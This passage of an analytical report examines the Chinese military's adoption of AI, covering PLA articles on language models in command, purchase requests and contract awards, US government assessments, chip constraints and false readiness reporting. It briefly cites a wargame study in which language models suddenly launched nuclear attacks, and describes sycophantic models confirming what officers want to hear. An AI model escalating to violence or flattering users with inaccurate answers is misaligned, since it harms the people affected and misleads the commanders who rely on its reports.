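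Bresnick's findings on data shortages and cyber weaknesses agree with those of Wang and colleagues. The agreement strengthens both sets of findings because the two studies used different articles from different years, but censorship and secrecy affect both collections. Other kinds of evidence can help, such as the thousands of published PLA purchase requests that Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examine in *China's Military AI Wish List*.

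### What Chinese writers say about language models in command

Bresnick's sample of articles ends a month after ChatGPT appeared, so it contains almost nothing about language models, the technology a Chinese headquarters would now be most likely to try. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes Chinese researchers' interest in using language models to combine intelligence from many sources. According to the security firm Recorded Future (2025), the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely adapted foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work, including early warning and decision support.

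Chinese writers have also become more specific about the dangers. Wang and colleagues found warnings about hallucinations, which are false statements that language models present as fact, and about "information cocoons", in which officers see only the sources and explanations their software selects. Another concern is that AI makes mistakes no human would, which officers may overlook because they cannot imagine them. According to one PLA article, AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it.

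Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University developed this idea in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a January 2025 article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The article is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is as capable as a person. Rong and Hu accept that AGI could reduce miscalculation, but they argue that precise predictions may also make leaders overconfident, and that if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence will be to strike first.

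Rong and Hu support their concern about control with a wargame study in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks". They attribute the study to Cornell University, but the article's translator identifies it as the 2024 study of model escalation by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. Like much of the earlier writing on trustworthiness, their article therefore relies on American research rather than PLA trials. The English version, posted on LessWrong, is an AI-assisted translation edited by the translator. The translator found no visible follow-up in PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as buying and deploying models. The article is an exception to the silence about escalation that Wang and colleagues describe, because it appeared in the middle of the period their study covers.

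Much of the writing is about the officers who would use these systems. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that a model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users must know its limits, ask the right questions and establish who is accountable. The PLA has long criticised some of its officers for "five incapables", meaning that they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with surprises. Officers with these weaknesses most need advice and are least able to notice when it is wrong.

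The remedies Wang and colleagues found include standard courses on AI, a library of teaching cases and software that adapts its recommendations to its user. One group of researchers suggests sending military staff to work with AI on large civilian construction projects. This would teach them to operate the software, but not in conditions where an enemy is trying to deceive it.

Official writers insist that commanders will keep control. A PLA Daily article on New Year's Eve 2024 said that AI should enhance human decision-makers "rather than replacing" them, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases that give the final decision or responsibility to a human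 commander. He found 45 articles with such phrases in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the insistence on human control grew only slightly faster than the subject. Lim's keyword searches also cannot capture irony, qualifications or context. He treats the results as evidence of what the institution is willing to say in public, and makes no claim about what officers believe.

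None of this shows how much commanders use language models today. Wang and colleagues found reports of PLA units using AI in warehouses and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up command decisions. The PLA might be keeping such uses secret, or it might not have got very far.

### False reports as training data

The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that Chinese intelligence officers are reluctant to contradict what their leaders already believe (FPRI, 2025). AI trained on their reports would learn the same omissions. The Chinese articles hardly mention this cause of bad data.

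Lim bases this argument on the recent purges of Chinese generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August, according to Lim, only Xi and one other member were left on a commission that normally has seven. He expects that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear.

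Suppose ten missile brigades each have 100 launchers, of which 60 work, but each reports that 90 work. Planning software then assigns 900 launchers to 900 targets, and 300 of those targets have no working launcher. A commander who checks the software's arithmetic will find no error.

Lim found 77 PLA Daily articles on the quality of training data in 2025, up from nine in 2018. The phrase "fabricated data" appeared in the newspaper 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. But Lim found no article connecting fear of the purges to the data that military AI would learn from. The editors could hardly publish one, because it would blame Xi's own campaign, so the lack of such articles does not show that officers have missed the problem. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results, which suggests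 that the leadership knows about false reporting.

Lim accepts that false reporting would affect some systems much more than others. A program that looks for submarines learns mostly from sensor data, which inflated readiness reports do not change, but software that advises a commander on whether his forces are ready for war depends heavily on what people report. This may also be the software the leadership most wants, if Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul are right that China's leaders hope AI can make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

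Language models could distort information further if they tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy. A PLA Daily article warned that this could lower the quality of command decisions, according to the careers site AcademicJobs. In the example of the brigades, an officer who asked such a model to confirm that 900 launchers were ready might well get the answer he wanted. A surprise inspection could find the 300 broken launchers first, if the inspectors were willing to report them.

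## What purchasing records and US government reports show about China's progress

The articles Bresnick read date from 2020 to 2022, and the PLA may since have solved some of the problems they describe. Its purchasing records are one way to check. When the PLA invites bids, it has to describe what it needs in enough detail for a company to build it, even if officers would never be allowed to publish a complaint on the same subject.

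### What the PLA asked for in 2023 and 2024

CSET's *Wish List* report covers more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals (notices inviting companies to bid for work) from January 2023 to December 2024. Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find the AI-related requests, and the model also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and referred to the Chinese originals, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

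The figure of 9,000 is not a count of military AI projects, because CSET's definition of "AI-related" includes virtual-reality equipment, smart manufacturing and data storage systems. CSET also included requests for satellite-tracking algorithms, some of which may involve only ordinary orbital mechanics. It did not count requests by task, because many are vague or cover several tasks. Readers cannot easily check the quotations, because the requests are no longer online and CSET left out references to them due to their sensitivity, though it invites questions.

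The requests for decision support range from world politics to single targets:

| Purpose | What the PLA asked for |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Software that predicts social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data |
| Planning | Help for commanders of campaigns in responding to "major international and domestic events" |
| Coordination | A system that controls more than 80 aircraft or drones at once over more than 200 miles |
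| Finding targets | Software that recognises camouflaged people, tracks ships with several kinds of sensor or identifies submarines by sonar |
| Judging results | Software that measures damage to buildings from drone pictures |

Most of the targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking things, which is also what Project Maven mainly does. The forecasting requests are more ambitious and much less likely to work, because there is too little data on past crises.

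They could still affect a crisis if Chinese leaders came to rely on them. Probasco and colleagues think the United States may have to rethink how it signals to Beijing. Suppose Washington moves an aircraft carrier away from Taiwan to calm a dispute and explains this in a private message. Software that reads the open web would pick up the ship's movement and headlines speculating about an attack, but not the message. A third country that wanted the dispute to get worse could supply more of those headlines.

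### What a request can and cannot prove

A request is good evidence that someone in the PLA wanted a product, but no evidence that a company delivered it, that it worked or that any unit uses it. Probasco and colleagues don't claim that it is. Many of the requests have small budgets and give the company only three to six months after signing to deliver, so the researchers think the PLA is mostly trying out prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and the records don't include secret purchases.

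The same request can also support opposite conclusions. Bresnick treated an engineer's recommendation as a sign of weakness, and by that logic a request for software to sharpen weak sonar signals means the signals are weak. Probasco and colleagues treat such requests as concrete steps towards Beijing's goals. Both can be right, because a military that pays to fix a problem has the problem and is working on it. Only the outcome would show whether the problem remains.

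Outcomes are the hardest part to see in the public record. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a company that does well on a public contract can later win contracts that the PLA never advertises. The public record might therefore look the same whether a prototype failed or now equips a whole fleet.

The short deadlines also leave less time for testing, which the Chinese writers considered essential. The autonomous weapon in the earlier example needed 36,000 trials, so a three-month project would have to run 400 a day. But a short deadline alone doesn't show carelessness. The US Air Force gives the software teams in its DASH experiments about two weeks, and a prototype needs far less testing than a system that troops will depend on. The danger is that a unit that likes a prototype may keep using it without further testing.

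### Who won the contracts

McFaul and colleagues used 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years to study military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

Almost three quarters of the 338 contract winners were companies that report no state ownership. Together these companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did, and two thirds of them were founded after 2010. Some universities without well-documented links to the defence sector also won work with clear military uses. Established suppliers still lead, though, since eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to defence. Ownership in China is often opaque, so some of the apparently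 private companies probably have links to the state.

The sums are small. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. By comparison, the agreements that the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million. That money may not all be spent, and the Chinese total leaves out secret contracts, but an average of $256,000 looks more like the price of a trial than of equipment for a whole military service.

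The number of awards rose by 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent. Some data for early 2023 are missing, so the trend is based on a single comparison between two years.

CSET found fewer than a third as many awards as requests, but the gap does not show how many projects were abandoned. The PLA may announce one project several times, first as an intention and then as a tender, and it may sign a contract without publishing the award.

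A contract may also reflect corruption rather than military need. Li Shangfu, the PLA's former head of equipment development, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, probably because of corruption in weapons purchasing, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). If officers were steering large contracts to their friends, they could have done the same with small ones.

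### What the Pentagon told Congress

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's armed forces, published just before Christmas 2025, mostly covers events in 2024. The Pentagon expects AI to be central to Chinese plans. The core concept of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), multi-domain precision warfare, developed from systems warfare. Under it, a network of sensors and command systems would use AI to find and strike weak points in American forces. The Pentagon also thinks the PLA is "almost certainly" adding AI to its wargames, which staff would use to show a commander the likely results of different plans.

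DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes officials as writing that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading American models in 2024. The officials list military uses for such models, including writing code for cyber operations and answering questions to help with military decisions. They also say that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to use private companies' breakthroughs. The passage describes what the PLA could do with language models but gives no example of a headquarters that relies on one.

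The Pentagon reports clear progress on two of the older obstacles. China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance by the end of 2024, and the PLA is investing in automated detection and tracking from low orbit. The PLA created an Information Support Force in April 2024 to run its networks, and later that year it practised joint command across several regions in exercises around Taiwan. China also launched the first satellites of two large communications constellations.

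The Pentagon counted more than 359 Chinese surveillance satellites in January 2024 and 67 launches during the year, which makes about 426. The higher total may include civilian satellites that the lower one left out. Either total would be a large increase since 2018.

The Pentagon describes other weaknesses as unresolved. Chinese leaders know that their forces have never used their current equipment in combat. The PLA issues its doctrine in generations, the last two in 1999 and 2020, and its leaders have complained that they cannot update it as they learn. That would make it hard to keep rules for AI current, because the technology can change several times between editions.

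Unlike CSET, the department can draw on secret intelligence, but it does not publish it. Readers therefore have to trust its analysts when they use words such as "probably". The department also has a reason to stress the threat from China, which justifies much of its budget. But it had a political reason to play down the threat in this edition, whose preface praises relations with China under President Trump.

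The last two editions appeared in December. The 2026 edition does not seem to have come out by early December 2026.

### Official estimates from 2026

James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in 2026 that China was modernising its forces quickly. The agency thinks this has continued despite purges of senior officers, according to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, which relays a Washington Times report. It also thinks Chinese leaders are not yet confident that the PLA is ready for a large operation against Taiwan, especially if the United States intervened. The estimate covers the armed forces as a whole, with little detail on any one technology, but it suggests that the purges have not stopped military purchasing.

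The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. According to *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, a summary by Syria's state news agency, SANA, the commission found that PLA exercises in 2026 included decision support systems for commanders and that units used AI to recognise targets and allocate fire among them.

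If this is accurate, it is stronger evidence of progress than any request, because a unit must have the software to practise with it. It still doesn't show how well the software performed. Exercises usually follow a plan, and officers hoping for promotion have reason to make new equipment look good to visitors.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published another report, mainly about Americans' use of Chinese AI models, with an annex on the AI company Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story republished by ChinaTechNews, the evidence includes several visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

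Purchasing records cited in the same story show that the PLA sought servers able to run two Chinese language models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, for a command system. It has also looked into using these and other Chinese models on isolated internal networks to write software and run AI agents. CSET's collection ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released the model that made it famous, so the committees' records may show more recent buying. But a server for a command system could be used for anything from drafting routine orders to ranking targets. The committees' chairmen are also campaigning for tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, which gives them a reason to choose the most alarming examples.

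### Chips and American models

The commission judged that the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind Nvidia and AMD in AI chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays CNBC. The commission named processors, memory, manufacturing equipment and CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program Nvidia's chips, as bottlenecks. American export controls widen the gap by limiting what China can buy.

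The purchasing records support this. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, though the requests do not show whether the chips arrived. Officers would have little reason to ask for chips that are harder to get if Chinese chips did the job equally well. SANA reports that the commission cited a CSET assessment from April 2026 that reached the same conclusion.

The chip shortage probably matters less for a headquarters than for a laboratory. Training a leading language model takes thousands of advanced chips, but a few servers can run the finished model for a staff that asks it some questions each day. A PLA command can download DeepSeek or Qwen, already trained, for free. Continuous work on sensor data is more demanding. To detect an unusual sound in the ocean, for example, software must first learn what the ocean normally sounds like. CSET found separate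 requests for storage and computing power for such projects.

Chinese developers have ways round the controls. The commission said that Chinese companies had rented time on Nvidia chips in other countries, including Malaysia, and the US Commerce Department issued a rule in mid-November to stop this. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. A developer can do this by training a weaker model to imitate a strong model's answers, which takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch.

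The House committees claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If so, the copying reduces the effects of the chip shortage but leaves Chinese developers dependent on new releases from their American rivals. It also does little for the shortage of military data, because American chatbots are not trained on data such as Chinese sonar recordings.

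### Staff and centralised command

The PLA hopes AI will make up for a shortage of skilled staff. According to the Pentagon's 2024 report, quoted by DefenseScoop, Chinese military researchers have complained of too few staff with the foreign language skills and understanding of other cultures needed for propaganda. The Pentagon thought language models could help. The PLA's purchase requests include software to translate Ukrainian and English for intelligence work.

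Software may well translate better than a tired conscript with a dictionary, but it could still render "the brigade will not move before Friday" as "the brigade will move before Friday". Someone in an office with ten readers of Ukrainian would probably notice that the report did not fit the others, but an office that bought the software because it had no such readers could not compare the translation with the original.

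China's leaders distrust their commanders' judgment and hope to support it with AI. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on AI could lead to miscalculation. The PLA has also tried to train its officers better. Since 2021, at least one revised course at its National Defense University has required them to act as a theatre commander in three scenarios. This is useful practice, but it doesn't give them combat experience.

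The Pentagon describes multi-domain precision warfare as putting joint forces under a centralised command. If analysts need 20 minutes to find a ship in satellite pictures, and three headquarters then take 15 minutes each to approve a strike, the whole process takes 65 minutes. Software that finds the ship in one minute cuts this to 46. A ship sailing at 30 knots will have moved 23 nautical miles in that time instead of about 33, so the missile still has to search for it. Letting the lowest headquarters decide would save 30 minutes, more than the software saves, but the leadership distrusts the officers who would make the decision.

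Centralisation also has advantages. A strong central authority can order every service to record data in the same way and stop a local commander from acting on a false alert. But it is poor at hearing bad news, which is Lim's worry about the purges.

In *Peace Disease*, a study for CSIS, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) look for evidence on such matters outside official documents. The title is a Chinese expression for the complacency of an army that has been at peace for too long. The researchers interviewed sailors, pilots and soldiers from countries including Japan, India and the Philippines who have encountered PLA forces. These witnesses can judge how well a Chinese crew handles its ship, but they can rarely tell what the software on its bridge recommended.

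### Fast progress or many small trials

One reason to think the PLA is progressing fast is that it can now take so much from civilian industry. In 2022 it would have had to develop a capable language model or pay someone to do it, and now it can download one. Hundreds of young companies compete for its contracts, and it gives them only months to deliver. If the commission's account of the 2026 exercises is right, some products have already reached units. Probasco and colleagues add that the United States has better models but could still fall behind in military use of AI.

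A sceptic would answer that the main difficulties described in the Chinese journals were data, sensors, standards and testing, and that downloading a civilian company's model supplies none of these. A thousand cheap trials by different companies could even leave the PLA with systems that cannot exchange data.

The sceptical case looks stronger for AI that advises on whether to fight, which depends on scarce data and honest reports, than for AI that recognises ships, because sensors have improved and pictures can be collected in peacetime. The two sides disagree mainly about how many trials lead to equipment that troops use every day. Better evidence would be contracts to maintain or update a system, orders for the same product from several units, or training manuals that explain what to do when the system fails. CSET's researchers could look for these in later records, though the PLA may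 well stop publishing them now that it knows outside researchers read them.

### The roadblocks in late 2026

In the table, "eased" means there is public evidence of improvement since 2022, and "unknown" means the PLA has paid for work on the problem but there is no public sign of the result. The last two roadblocks come mainly from later writing, not from the articles in Bresnick's sample.

| Roadblock | Newest evidence | Verdict |
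|---|---|---|
| AI that nobody can explain or fully trust | Articles from 2024 and 2025 still warn of invented facts and mistakes no human would make; the PLA seeks language models anyway | Persisting |
| Intruders and tampered data | Requests for tools that detect intrusions and backdoors | Unknown |
| Weak or jammed communications | New force to run networks, more satellites, joint exercises; no test in war | Eased |
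| Too little realistic data | Chinese researchers still report a shortage, according to the commission in November 2026 | Persisting |
| Poor sensors | Many more surveillance satellites; continued requests to improve sonar | Eased in space, persisting under water |
| No common standards | Requests for software to link different networks; 1,560 suppliers to coordinate | Unknown |
| Too little testing | Awards include test equipment; many projects last only three to six months | Unknown |
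| Dependence on foreign technology | Requests for Nvidia and AMD chips; Chinese chips still behind; reported copying of American models | Persisting |
| Officers and staff without the right skills | Revised courses, but leaders still look to AI to make up for weak officers | Persisting |
| Centralised command | Core concept keeps command centralised; purges of senior officers | Persisting |
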